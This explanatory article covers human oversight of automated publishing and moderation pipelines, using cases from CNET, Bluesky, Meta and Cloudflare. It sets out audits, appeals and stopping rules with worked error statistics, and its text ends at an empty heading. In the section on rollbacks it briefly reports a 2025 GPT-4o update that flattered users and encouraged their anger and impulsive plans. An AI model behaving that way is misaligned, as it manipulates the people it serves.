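# Stopping automated content pipelines and keeping human review open: audits, halts and escalation in content production and moderation

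## What automated content pipelines are and where people work in them

An automated content pipeline is a series of software steps that handles text, images or video with little or no human work on most items. Publishers run production pipelines, which draft, check and publish content. Social networks and other sites that carry users' posts run moderation pipelines, which assess those posts and the accounts behind them, and can attach a warning label, hide or delete a post, or ban the account. Both kinds sometimes make mistakes, and even a small error rate produces many errors when a pipeline handles thousands or millions of items a day. So the operator needs people who can find mistakes, correct them and, when there are too many, shut the system off. These jobs can conflict. For example, a publisher that shuts down its whole system after a run of bad articles may also lock its editors out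 of the articles they were about to correct.

### From source to published article

In a production pipeline, a model turns a source, such as a finished news story, a press release or a transcript, into a draft. Software, often a second model, checks the draft, and then an editor reads it and approves, changes or rejects it. Software then publishes the drafts that pass both checks.

Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, describes something close to this full sequence at VG, Norway's largest newspaper. For each of roughly 200 new articles a day, one model suggests a headline, search terms and other details. A second model checks the suggestion before any journalist sees it. The journalist then checks it, and in some of the newsrooms that use the system an editor does too. (Trattner runs a research centre that VG's owner helps to fund,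 and discloses this.)

Some news outlets publish stories without a human editor's approval. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) describes several of the roughly 30 newsrooms worldwide that have built their work around AI from the start. At Redazione Zero, an Italian general-news site, two AI agents gather the day's news separately, the system picks and writes the stories under a public editorial charter, and separate AI verifiers check the facts and block publication if they detect an error. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules but does not approve stories before they are published. A person is more involved at RuntimeWire, an American outlet. Its founder, Ryan Merket, gave the system a transcript from a security conference and decided that one disclosure in it was news. The story was published about six minutes after the system received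 the transcript. If the evidence had been weak, the story would have been put on *hold*, neither published nor rejected while it waited for review.

Even when an editor approves each item, the approval covers only what the editor saw. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) considers a system that rewrites one approved report for many different readers. Approving the original does not guarantee that the rewritten versions agree with it, and an editor cannot read a thousand versions. The paper proposes keeping every version traceable to a reviewed original and focusing checks on the essential information.

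The EU's AI Act draws a similar line. Since 2 August 2026 it has required publishers to label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless the text has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) define human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by people with relevant knowledge, with fact-checking as the minimum. Spell-checking, a cursory sign-off and automated review do not qualify, and any substantive AI change after the sign-off voids the exception. By that test, Redazione Zero's verifiers do not count as human review.

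### From post to appeal

Moderation usually follows a different order, with posts judged after they are already public. Bluesky, a social network with about 41 million users at the end of 2025, is unusually easy to study because it publishes a log of the moderation labels it applies.

Every image and video on Bluesky goes to an outside company, Hive, which runs it through a *classifier*, a model that scores how likely an item is to break a rule or contain an error. A photograph might score 0.97 for self-harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. A rule engine then compares the score with a *threshold*, the score at which the system acts by itself or sends the item to a person. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, took the thresholds from code that Bluesky released in 2024 and may have changed since. In that code, a self-harm score of 0.96 or more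 triggers the self-harm label, so the photograph would get that label. Hive returns scores for 128 visual classes, and the rules use 16 of them.

Bluesky (2026) reported that high-confidence flags may bring immediate action, while weaker ones go to moderators first. Users' own reports, 9.97 million of them in 2025, also go to moderators. These items wait in a *queue*, a list of cases for a person to decide. In Ozone, Bluesky's moderation tool, a team lead can set up a queue that takes only spam reports against accounts (AT Protocol, *Report-Based Moderation in Ozone*, 2026). Bluesky also has a form of hold for accounts. During large spam attacks in 2025, its software put a "needs-review" label on about 370,000 accounts, which limits the effect on the user until a moderator has had time to look.

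A moderator who cannot settle a case can pass it to someone with more knowledge, time or authority, which is called *escalation*. In Ozone, one click flags the report for senior review with a note explaining the difficulty.

An *appeal* is an affected person's request to have a decision reviewed. For example, an illustrator whose drawing has been labeled "porn" can ask Bluesky to look again. In 2025, 267,509 Bluesky users appealed at least once, and Bluesky says a person reviewed every appeal. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires online platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means, and to reverse wrong decisions without undue delay.

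All of this depends on a *review path*, meaning the access, records, queue, staff and authority a person needs to re-examine a decision and reverse it. An Ozone report, for example, shows the reported post, the reporter's comment, the current assignee and a timestamped history of every step on one screen, next to the buttons for acting on it. The path fails if any element is missing. Ozone's triage staff can read, escalate or close a report, but they cannot label or take down anything, so a team made up only of triage staff could examine a mistake but not fix it.

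### Before the action, after it, and over the whole system

VG's journalists review each of the model's suggestions before it goes any further. Bluesky's moderators do the same for labels that call for judgement, and in 2025 they applied all 295,380 "rude" labels by hand. Reviewing items before action is the most direct protection, but it takes the most labour because every item adds work. It is also rare at scale, and automated systems applied 95.34% of Bluesky's 16.49 million labels that year.

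After the pipeline acts, people handle appeals and carry out audits. An *audit* checks a sample of items, or all of them, to estimate how often the pipeline is wrong. For example, an editor might pick 100 of yesterday's summaries at random and count those with a factual mistake. Audits and appeals find different errors. A random sample includes cases nobody complained about, while an appeal needs someone who noticed the decision, minded it and knew how to object. Nobody appeals when the system fails to label a harmful post.

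Other people oversee the system as a whole. They choose the rules, set the thresholds and have the power to stop it. A *stop* is any action that ends or suspends a pipeline's output, in whole or in part. For example, a newspaper might turn off AI summaries of court reports but leave the sports summaries running. In some designs, overseeing the system is the only role people have before publication. *Autonomous Editorial Systems and Computational Investigation with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a system in which humans define goals, constraints and operating parameters but do not pick individual headlines, summaries or rankings. Salmeri has much the same role at Redazione Zero. Someone in this role can affect every item but has read none of them in advance, so they rely on audits, complaints and automatic alarms to decide whether to stop the pipeline.

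### Measuring human involvement on Bluesky

Platforms often say that software and people moderate content together, but outsiders can rarely check this. To try to do so for Bluesky, Singh and colleagues collected its public log of labels for all of 2025, retrieved the posts behind 10.68 million of them, and measured how long after each post was created its label appeared. They hypothesized that labels applied in bulk within seconds are probably automatic, while delays of hours or days suggest substantial human involvement. The table compares these delays with the share of each label that Bluesky says its staff applied by hand.

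| Label | Median delay | 95th percentile | Applied by hand, according to Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|
| porn ("adult" in Bluesky's figures) | 5.5 seconds | 55 seconds | 1% |
| nudity | 8.1 seconds | 32 days | 18% |
| self-harm | 10.2 seconds | 10.3 days | 8% |
| takedown (post removed) | 8.5 hours | 13.8 days | not given |
| rude | 8.4 days | 52.3 days | 100% |
| threat | 10.8 days | 58.7 days | 100% |
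| sexual-figurative (sexual themes in art) | 10.8 days | 150.7 days | 0% |
| intolerant | 13 days | 80.4 days | 100% |

The method works well at the extremes. People can't read millions of posts within six seconds of each one appearing, and the three labels that Bluesky says it applies entirely by hand all have median delays of more than a week.

Intermediate delays are less reliable evidence of who applied a label, because they measure only waiting time. The delay is counted from when the user posts, so it includes the time before anyone reported the post and the time the report sat in a queue. Bluesky had significant review backlogs in early 2025, which would have lengthened delays even if moderators spent no longer on each decision. The median also hides cases where both people and software applied the same label. The median delay for "nudity" was 8.1 seconds, which suggests automation,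 yet people applied almost a fifth of those labels, which is visible only in the long tail of delays.

Slow automated removals can also look like human work. Half of all takedowns came between 7.3 and 9.7 hours after the post, an unusually narrow range for human work. Singh and colleagues prepared 210,516 taken-down posts for a later analysis, and 31,129 remained after they removed duplicates. A scheduled job that deletes copies of the same spam would produce this pattern, but so would a moderator using a bulk-removal tool, and the log doesn't show which it was.

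The "sexual-figurative" row shows that the company's figures need interpreting too. Bluesky lists no manual labels there, yet the median delay is almost eleven days. Singh and colleagues explain the gap with Bluesky's report for the previous year, which says the label was mostly applied when users appealed against an automatic label on figurative art. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the check on the proxy comes from the company whose claims the proxy was supposed to test. The delays are good enough to separate "porn" from "rude", but not to estimate what share of a mixed label people decided.

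In the same study, two of the researchers, with a third to break ties, checked the labels' accuracy by judging 1,000 labelled posts and 1,000 random ones. They judged 83.7% of the labelled posts to be harmful, a share known as precision. They also found 27 harmful posts in the random set. Bluesky had labelled 6 of these, so its recall (the share of harmful posts that the system catches) was 0.222.

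The recall estimate rests on 27 posts, so a handful either way would change it a lot. The precision sample included about 111 posts for each of nine labels, although "porn" labels outnumber "threat" labels by more than 600 to one. The 83.7% figure is therefore closer to an average across kinds of label than to the chance that a typical label is right. The researchers agreed with every "porn" label they checked. Precision was lower for manual labels (0.755) than for automated ones (0.903), but this is more likely due to missing context than to people labeling less accurately than software. Most "rude" and "threat" posts are replies, and the researchers judged them without seeing the thread.

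Ten of the 27 harmful posts were of the kind that Bluesky's software looks for, and it caught six. The other 17 were of the kind that moderators handle, and none had a label. Moderators mostly see posts that someone has reported, so they never judged those 17. The software missed some posts because their scores were below its threshold. In a separate test of image posts, the researchers found 36 harmful ones that the software had missed, and 22 of these had scored at least 0.55 on a relevant class but stayed under the threshold.

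Bluesky's log also records corrections, and the study counted 206,724 removals of post labels. The median time from when a post was created to when its label was removed was 21 hours for "self-harm" and about two weeks for "rude" and "intolerant". These times include the wait before the label was applied, so they overstate how long an appeal takes.

### What a stop does to each kind of pipeline

When a publisher's production pipeline halts, readers get articles late or not at all, because nothing is published until the pipeline releases it. Halting a moderation pipeline lets content through, because users' posts appear on the platform before the pipeline processes them. If Bluesky turned off its automatic labelling, the roughly half a million posts with pictures or video that its users upload each day would keep appearing, and people who had asked not to see pornography would see it.

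Stopping is often the cautious choice for a publisher, though it has a downside when the withheld item is a storm warning. A platform has no similarly cautious option, because leaving a faulty classifier on means more wrong labels and bans, and turning it off means more spam, threats and gore. Turning it off also doesn't undo earlier labels and bans, which stay in place until someone reverses them.

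The contrast between moderation and production depends on when posts are screened. Some platforms check a post before it appears. Northeastern University's *Content Moderation Techniques* describes how a keyword blocklist can make the system refuse a post outright. If such a platform accepts only screened posts, a stop blocks everyone's posts, so stopping moderation works like stopping production.

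### A publisher with 2,000 items a day

A hypothetical publisher's production pipeline releases 2,000 items a day. Its ten reviewers each spend six hours a day on checks, and each check takes four minutes, so together they can make 900 checks a day. Those 900 have to cover checks before release, audits and appeals.

Four minutes is long compared with the checking times at Bergens Tidende, a regional daily in Norway where a model writes a short version of each finished story. The paper's development editor told Trattner that the reporter needs between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to check it, and that an editor's check adds a minute or two. Nobody timed the work, so these are estimates, and they describe a reporter checking a summary of a story he or she has just written. The invented publisher's reviewers did not write the items, so they have to open the source and work out the right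 answer before they can tell whether the pipeline got it wrong.

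## How audits and appeals show that a pipeline should stop

The hypothetical publisher has 900 checks a day for 2,000 items, so it can't recheck everything its pipeline releases. It can check a random sample and decide in advance how many errors in the sample will stop the pipeline. It can also learn of errors from reader complaints, successful appeals, or a full audit prompted by an embarrassing mistake. Each of these methods misses some errors, and none will stop the pipeline unless someone is responsible for acting on the results.

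### A stopping rule for the example publisher

Suppose the publisher tolerates defects in 1% of its items, where a defect is any error that needs a correction. Every day its reviewers check a random 200 of the 2,000 items, and the publisher stops the pipeline if they find six or more defects. This audit takes 800 minutes and uses 200 of the day's 900 checks.

A pipeline with a true defect rate of 1% will average two defects per sample, but some samples will contain none and a few will contain six or more through bad luck. If every item has the same independent chance p of being defective, the chance of finding exactly k defects in a sample of n items is

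C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. With n = 200 and p = 0.01, the chances of zero, one, two, three, four and five defects are 13.4%, 27.1%, 27.2%, 18.1%, 9.0% and 3.6%. These add up to 98.4%, which leaves 1.6% for six or more. So the rule halts a sound pipeline on about 2% of days, or roughly six times a year. If a fault pushes the defect rate up to 4%, the average sample contains eight defects, and the same sum gives an 81% chance of six or more. The rule then misses the fault on almost one day in five, but it misses it two days running only about 3% of the time.

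A lower limit catches more faults and causes more false halts:

| Stop at this many defects in 200 | Days halted at a 1% defect rate (false halts) | Days halted at 2% | Days halted at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.2% | 56.9% | 96.0% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 37.1% | 90.5% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 21.3% | 81.4% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 10.9% | 69.2% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 55.0% |

With a limit of four, the publisher halts a sound pipeline about once a week. With a limit of eight, it does so less than once in two years, but it misses 45% of the days when the defect rate is 4%, and about 80 defective items reach readers on each of those days. Evelyn Douek, a scholar of content moderation quoted in Platformer's *Facebook admits its mistakes* (2022), has written that moderation always produces some mistakes, so people have to decide how many to accept and which kind they prefer. The right limit can't be calculated from these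 rates alone. A publisher of advice on medicines should probably stop at four, while a publisher of football results might accept seven.

The publisher can reduce both false halts and missed problems only by checking more items. If it checks 400 items a day and stops the pipeline at nine defects, false halts stay at about 2% of days, and it catches a 4% defect rate 98% of the time. But this uses 400 of the 900 checks, leaving fewer for appeals and for review before release.

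Adding up the daily samples over a week works well for catching smaller faults and requires no extra checks. A defect rate of 2% is double what the publisher tolerates, yet the daily rule catches it on only about one day in five. Over a week the publisher checks 1,400 items, which at a 1% rate should contain 14 defects. If it stops the pipeline whenever the weekly total reaches 23, it halts a sound pipeline in about 2% of weeks and catches a 2% defect rate in about 85% of them. Using the daily rule for seven days would catch that fault slightly less often (81%) and would halt a sound pipeline in 11% of weeks. But the publisher has to wait for the weekly total, so it makes sense to run both rules, with the daily one for large faults and the weekly one for small ones.

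### What a random sample misses

A random sample is poor at finding a fault confined to a small part of the output. Suppose the pipeline summarises 20 court reports a day, and a bad update makes every one of them wrong while the defect rate for everything else stays at 1%. The overall defect rate rises only to about 2%, so the daily rule will probably take several days to halt the pipeline. A separate sample of court reports would reveal the fault in the first item checked. The publisher therefore needs separate samples for the categories where mistakes do the most harm, even if those categories are a small share of the output.

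The count also treats a misspelt company name and a false accusation of fraud as one defect each. A publisher can correct for this by adding a second rule that a single error of the worst kind is enough to stop the pipeline.

The percentages above also assume that reviewers recognise every defect they look at. If they miss a quarter of them, a true rate of 4% looks like 3%, and the daily rule catches it on 56% of days instead of 81%. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, warns that the people who label samples of removed posts for its audits sometimes call a violation harmless, or the reverse. It may have two people label the same sample and a third break ties.

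Even if the reviewers make no mistakes, the result is uncertain. Six defects in 200 is 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to about 6%. That's enough to justify a stop, but the publisher still doesn't know how many of the day's other 1,800 items need correcting. It would need a full audit to find out, which would take all ten reviewers more than two days for one day's output. Full audits are practical for small batches, or for a large batch when there is already good reason to think it's bad.

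### CNET, 2022–23

On 11 November 2022, CNET, an American technology and consumer-advice site, published an explainer called "What Is a Credit Card Charge-Off?", written with an in-house AI tool under the byline "CNET Money Staff", and it continued with dozens more through mid-January, according to Engadget's *CNET's new guidelines for AI journalism met with union pushback* (2023). The 77 articles made up about 1% of what the site published in that period. Readers had to click on the byline to learn that automation was involved.

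Connie Guglielmo, then CNET's editor-in-chief, said that editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the AI drafts before publishing them. In January 2023 Futurism, another technology site, noticed that AI was writing CNET's articles and then found mistakes in one of them. CBS News, in *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires*, described a correction to an article on compound interest. The article had suggested that a saver who deposited $10,000 at 3% would earn $10,300 in a year, when the right figure is $300.

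CNET paused the tool, and its money team audited the 77 stories. The team had to correct 41 of them (53%), Engadget reported in *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*. Guglielmo said that a small number needed substantial correction and that others had minor issues, such as transposed numbers, incomplete company names or vague language. She gave no breakdown, but the 53% is not a rate of serious error. Some corrections replaced phrases that were "not entirely original". CNET said that either the editor hadn't used the plagiarism checker properly or the checker had missed the copied text.

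Accounts differ on how much checking the stories had received. Engadget's *CNET pauses publication of AI-written stories amid controversy* rejected CNET's statement that people had "thoroughly" edited and fact-checked them, and reported that CNET started reviewing the pieces only after Futurism found serious errors. Guglielmo's account and Engadget's can both be partly true, since an editor can improve a draft's wording without recalculating the interest. Either way, more than half of the stories were published with errors.

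A very small audit would probably have found this. If someone at CNET had picked five of the 77 stories at random and checked them against independent sources, they would have had a 98% chance of including at least one of the 41. Instead, the stories stayed up for as long as two months before an outsider complained about one of them, and only the audit found the rest. Few readers would notice a transposed number in an article about bank accounts, and people who look up compound interest are often the least able to tell that the answer is wrong.

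Guglielmo said that CNET would restart the tool when it felt confident that the tool and its editorial processes "will prevent both human and AI errors". No tool or newsroom could meet that condition if it is read literally. The condition also didn't include a sample to check, an error rate to reach or a person to decide, so outsiders could not tell whether CNET had met it.

A vague condition did little to prevent publication at Bankrate, a finance site that Red Ventures owns along with CNET. The pause of 20 January covered Bankrate too, but Christian, in *CNET Sister Site Restarts AI Articles, Immediately Publishes Idiotic Error*, found that two more AI articles appeared there in the following days and a third about a week later. The third described a 5/1 adjustable-rate mortgage as a 30-year loan, though lenders also offer shorter terms. Red Ventures withdrew all three after Futurism asked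 about them.

About a month after the pause, Red Ventures was preparing to restart. Harrison Dupré, in *CNET’s Owner Preparing to Restart Publishing AI-Generated Content*, reported from leaked audio of a meeting that executives had completed the "first part" of a content audit. They promised a more accurate plagiarism checker, source links in the drafts and an expert board to fact-check every AI article. In the same meeting, a vice president said experts had reviewed most of Bankrate's AI articles, "but not all of them".

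Bankrate resumed publishing automated articles in June 2023, with a notice that an editor had thoroughly edited and fact-checked each one. Futurism compared one of them, on the best places to live in Colorado, with the public data it cited. The article gave Boulder's median home price as $1,075,000, but the source had about $764,000. Its figures for salaries, unemployment, job growth and well-being were also wrong. Bankrate deleted the article. A spokesperson said the editor had confirmed the numbers against the material provided, but that the material came from an out-of-date dataset. Futurism doubted that account because the article hadn't mentioned Boulder a month earlier. If the account is true, anyone who audited the article against the same dataset would also have passed it, so auditors need to check figures against the original source.

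CNET itself was more cautious. In June 2023 it said that the tool, by then named RAMP, would not write full stories, and staff writers rewrote the old explainers under their own names. CNET did use RAMP again for narrower work. Its AI policy, updated in July 2024, cited a guide to internet providers in Bismarck, North Dakota (CNET, 2023). For that guide, RAMP had gathered speeds and prices from a database and drafted text that a staff writer then checked. The same policy said that CNET was "not actively publishing new RAMP-bylined work", so as of mid-2024 it had not resumed the AI-written explainers.

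### The Colombian police cartoon

Nobody at CNET had noticed the problem. In the next case, Meta had plenty of its own evidence of the fault but did not fix it.

In September 2020, during widespread protests after a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon version of the national police crest. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground with batons, and the words "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". Meta removed the post 16 months later, in January 2022. By then it had three views and no user reports.

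Meta's software removed the cartoon automatically. Meta keeps Media Matching Service banks, which are collections of images its reviewers have already ruled on. The software turns each banked image into a string of data called a hash, looks for matching posts, and takes the action Meta has set for that bank, such as deleting the post or adding a warning screen. Some banks check only new uploads, while others also scan existing posts. A reviewer had mistakenly put the cartoon in a bank for criminal organisations. Meta says two reviewers must agree before an image enters that kind of bank, so its main safeguard against mistaken entries had also failed.

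The software then removed identical copies across the platform. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) decision, 215 users appealed and 210 of them (98%) won. (The Board hears appeals against Meta's moderation. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its policy recommendations don't.) In effect, Meta's reviewers decided 210 times that the image broke no rule, but each decision restored only one post and left the image in the bank.

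Meta had an alert for this situation, and the numbers of removals and successful appeals triggered it around the time of the removal. The alert went to an engineering team, but when the Board raised the case a month later, nobody had reviewed the entry. The Board couldn't establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for re-reviewing content, and Meta didn't say when it would have dealt with the alert. Meta restored the remaining posts and canceled the penalties on users' accounts only after the Board selected the case.

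The user whose case reached the Board was one of the few whose appeals had failed. Meta's reviewer upheld the removal but changed the reason from the rule on dangerous organisations to the rule on incitement, and Meta later admitted that both decisions were wrong. If the appeal had succeeded, the user would have had no removal to contest, so the outside review that finally got the entry removed depended on Meta's second mistake.

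A stopping rule for appeals could have paused the cartoon's entry much sooner. Suppose one in ten appeals succeeds when an image has been banked correctly, and Meta pauses an entry when at least three of its first five appeals succeed. A correct entry would have less than a 1% chance of being paused. An entry with the cartoon's success rate would almost certainly be paused, after five appeals instead of 215. Meta could tolerate some false alarms, because each would pause one entry and require one re-review, whereas a false halt at the example publisher holds up 2,000 items.

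Such a rule depends on people appealing. Meta gave the Board the total number of cartoon removals but barred it from publishing the figure, so outsiders can't tell whether 215 appeals represent most of the affected users or a tiny fraction. A wrongly banked image that only five people had posted might never draw enough appeals to trigger the rule. Because all 215 appeals concern the same image, the 98% can't be used to estimate how often Meta's banks are wrong in general.

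### The Board's recommendations and Meta's answers

The Board made three recommendations, each with a test for whether Meta had carried it out. First, Meta should reassess banked content that draws many appeals, many of them successful. The Board would consider this done once Meta disclosed the rates that trigger a reassessment and publicly confirmed that the mechanism was active for all banks that target violating content. Second, Meta should limit the time between flagging an entry and removing it, state a goal for that time, and provide a year of data on its progress. Third, Meta should publish the error rates of its banks for each content policy.

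Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, records that the company agreed to the first recommendation in part. Meta said that most banks already had automated alerts for spikes in appeals, and that more of its teams were expected to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker". This pauses a group of matching items for another staff review after a small number of successful appeals, if a large enough share of the appeals succeed. Staff would move harmless images to an "ignore" bank, which prevents further removals. The circuit breaker is similar to the five-appeal rule above, but Meta didn't publish its thresholds, and some teams didn't have it yet.

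On the second, Meta said that for some established banks its teams pull out entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours for potential re-review. It declined to set one time limit for all banks because their uses differ too much, but promised to share the individual standards with the Board. The 48 hours covers only part of the delay that worried the Board. In the cartoon's case, the alert came promptly and the delay was in getting a person to look at it, so the useful figure is the time from the alert to the last restored post.

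Meta refused the third recommendation, arguing that error rates for single banks would be misleading because a later step in the process may correct an earlier mistake. That's a fair objection to reading the figures in isolation, but in this case the later step, the appeal, corrected 210 posts and left their common cause in place. An error rate for the bank could have revealed that cause.

### Meta's cut in automated enforcement in 2025

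In January 2025 Meta stopped whole categories of enforcement. It had been removing millions of posts a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes, not counting its action against large spam attacks. Even at two million removals a day, that would mean 200,000 to 400,000 mistaken removals a day.

Meta stopped scanning proactively for what it called less severe violations and said it would wait for users to report them. Its automated systems would focus on illegal and high-severity material such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company audited its automated systems, turned off those that made too many mistakes so it could work on them, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. It reported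 that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. By August it put the reduction at more than 75%, in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

Turning off a classifier is bound to reduce wrong removals, but the amount of harmful content that then stays up is harder to measure. Meta tracks this as prevalence, an estimate of how much of what people see breaks a given rule. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its work to reduce mistakes. Prevalence barely changed in most other categories.

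These numbers are small, but the prevalence of graphic content rose by more than a quarter. It rose again to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* attributes to real-world events. Meta has also started using AI to measure prevalence, so the 2025 and 2026 figures may not be strictly comparable.

Critics objected to both the evidence and the process. Meta gave no examples of overreach and no data on error rates when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the changes, according to BusinessWorld's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that Meta hadn't explained how it calculated the 50% drop in mistakes, and that spam removals had fallen from 730 million to 366 million in a quarter. Removals could have fallen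 because there was less spam or because Meta detected less of it, and the count alone doesn't show which.

The Oversight Board criticized Meta for acting "hastily" and for publishing nothing about any human rights assessment it made beforehand. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Board called on Meta to examine whether less automated detection would have uneven consequences around the world. The halved error rate can't answer that question, because it came from an audit limited to the United States and Meta was rolling out the change globally.

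Meta later reported in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. The large denominator makes this sound better than it is, because 0.1% of even 100 billion is 100 million. The figure also can't be compared with the earlier "one or two in ten", which was a share of removals, not of all content.

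The same report says that Meta's rate of mistakes held steady in the last quarter of 2025 while the number of wrong removals more than doubled. Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains that if the company removes more content at the same accuracy, wrong removals grow in proportion. A stopping rule based only on the error rate would not trigger in such a quarter, although twice as many people had lost posts they were entitled to keep. A rule based only on the count would halt a system simply because it was removing more content, so an operator that cares about the people affected has to set a limit on each.

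## How a pipeline is stopped

When errors exceed the limit an operator has set, the operator has to decide what kind of stop to use, how much of the pipeline to stop, and who gives the order. Some of these options are available only if the operator prepared for them in advance.

### Slowing, pausing, going back and withdrawing

The mildest way to stop a pipeline is to slow it until people can keep up with checking its output. If the example publisher cut its output from 2,000 items a day to 700, its reviewers could check every item before release and still have 200 of their 900 daily checks for audits and complaints. The publisher would need a rate limit that staff can change quickly and an order of priority for the 700 places, since a storm warning might otherwise wait behind football results. A platform can slow its moderation pipeline by raising a classifier's threshold so that the software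 acts on fewer posts, as Meta did with some of its systems in 2025.

A pause halts output until somebody restarts it. CNET paused its writing tool in this way in January 2023. The operator needs a reliable way to both start and lift a pause. Discord, a chat platform, intended its software to pause a user's uploads while staff reviewed an image that resembled known harmful material. Instead, from May 2026, a bug caused the software to ban about 8,200 accounts over harmless images, and the bans stayed in place after staff had cleared the users, according to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026).

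If an update caused the problem, the operator can restore the previous version. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. Three days later the company began to restore an earlier version (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). To do this, an operator needs a saved copy of the old model and the prompts, thresholds and data it used. A publisher that rents its model from another company can restore an old version only while that company still offers it. Restoring the old version won't help if the fault lies elsewhere. Bankrate blamed an out-of-date dataset for its wrong Boulder house prices, and an older model would have used the same data.

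None of these stops changes what the pipeline has already released, so the operator may have to withdraw items. A publisher can delete, correct or replace its articles. The Washington Sun removed or updated articles that had improperly used AI and replaced at least one with an editor's note, according to Editor and Publisher's *Washington Sun removes, updates articles that improperly used AI* (2026). The publisher needs a record of everywhere each item went, including newsletters, apps and partner sites, or it may correct its own page while the wrong version stays up on someone else's. On a platform, withdrawal means restoring the posts and accounts that the pipeline wrongly removed.

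### From one item to the whole pipeline

In March 2026 Tumblr's software wrongly banned several users, some of them trans. Tumblr's owner, Automattic, said it had disabled "that system" and restored the users while it worked on improvements, according to The Verge Today's *Tumblr automated account bans march 2026* (2026). Automattic could stop one system because it knew which one had made the bans. A narrow stop always depends on knowing which system produced an item or decision, so the pipeline has to record this when it produces each one.

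| Scope of the stop | What must exist beforehand | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| One item | An ID for the item and a way to hold it | The pipeline publishes the item again on its next run |
| One rule, such as an entry in an image bank | A record of which rule produced each decision | Staff reverse decisions one by one while the rule makes new ones |
| One template, such as court reports | A template name on every item and a separate switch for each template | The publisher has to stop the football results too |
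| One model version | A version label on every item and a saved earlier version | Nobody can tell which items the faulty version wrote |
| The whole pipeline | A tested switch and a plan for urgent items | The switch fails, or storm warnings stop along with everything else |

Labeling every item with its template name and model version saves a great deal of work when a fault is found. Suppose the example publisher installs a new model at noon on Monday, and at noon on Thursday an editor discovers that it misstates prison terms in court reports. The pipeline has released 6,000 items since the update, and 60 of them are court reports. One reviewer can use the labels to recheck those 60 in four hours. Without them, the ten reviewers would need almost seven days of full-time work to check all 6,000 items. Publication times are a poor substitute because an operator may first try a new version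 on a small share of items while the old version is still publishing.

The switch can itself be faulty. Cloudflare, which relays and filters traffic for many websites, has a "killswitch" for turning off a malfunctioning rule. Its engineers had used the switch successfully in several incidents, but never on a rule that runs another set of rules. On 5 December 2025, they followed the standard procedure to turn off a rule of that type, which ran an internal testing tool that had no effect on customers. The change reached the entire network within seconds and exposed a years-old bug. The bug disrupted service for 25 minutes, affecting customers that account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025).

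Cloudflare has since moved most configuration changes to a gradual rollout, with monitoring that automatically reverses a change if it causes trouble. This limits the damage if an emergency stop switch is faulty, but stopping a pipeline gradually also leaves it running wherever the stop hasn't yet arrived. The operator can avoid much of this tradeoff by testing the switch in advance on every kind of rule and template it may have to stop.

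### Who may stop it

An automatic rule can act within seconds and at any hour, but it responds only to the errors someone set it up to count. A reviewer can notice a problem nobody anticipated, such as an article that confuses a defendant with a witness. A senior manager can better judge the wider consequences of a halt, but usually takes the longest to reach.

The harm caused by the delay depends on the fault. The example publisher releases about 83 items an hour around the clock. If it takes four hours to reach a manager, about 330 more items go out. About 13 of them are defective if the defect rate is 4%, and all of them are if the fault spoils every item. A needless halt of the same length would delay about 330 items, nearly all of them sound. The publisher could reasonably wait for a manager when the defect rate is 4%, but it needs a faster way to stop a fault that spoils every item.

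Letting every reviewer stop the whole pipeline is fast but leads to more needless halts. If each of the ten reviewers makes one mistaken stop every 60 days, the publisher has a needless halt every six days. A mistaken stop disrupts much less if it covers only one template. Halting court reports for four hours, for example, delays three or four items. So it makes sense to let any reviewer stop an item or a template immediately, but to let only a duty editor or, in extreme cases, an automatic rule stop the whole pipeline.

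On a platform, the timing of a mistake can matter more than the number of items it affects. In autumn 2026, Meta's platforms restricted Brazilian President Lula's election campaign, the No Kings protest coalition and a Florida Senate candidate. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Meta blamed errors in its systems each time. A candidate who loses a page two days before a vote gains little if it is restored the following week, so someone with the power to stop a faulty rule has to be on duty that weekend.

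That person also needs working access to the controls. Cloudflare used to restrict emergency access to a handful of people. It has since set up backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 employees took part in an emergency drill on 7 April 2026.

### The software circuit breaker

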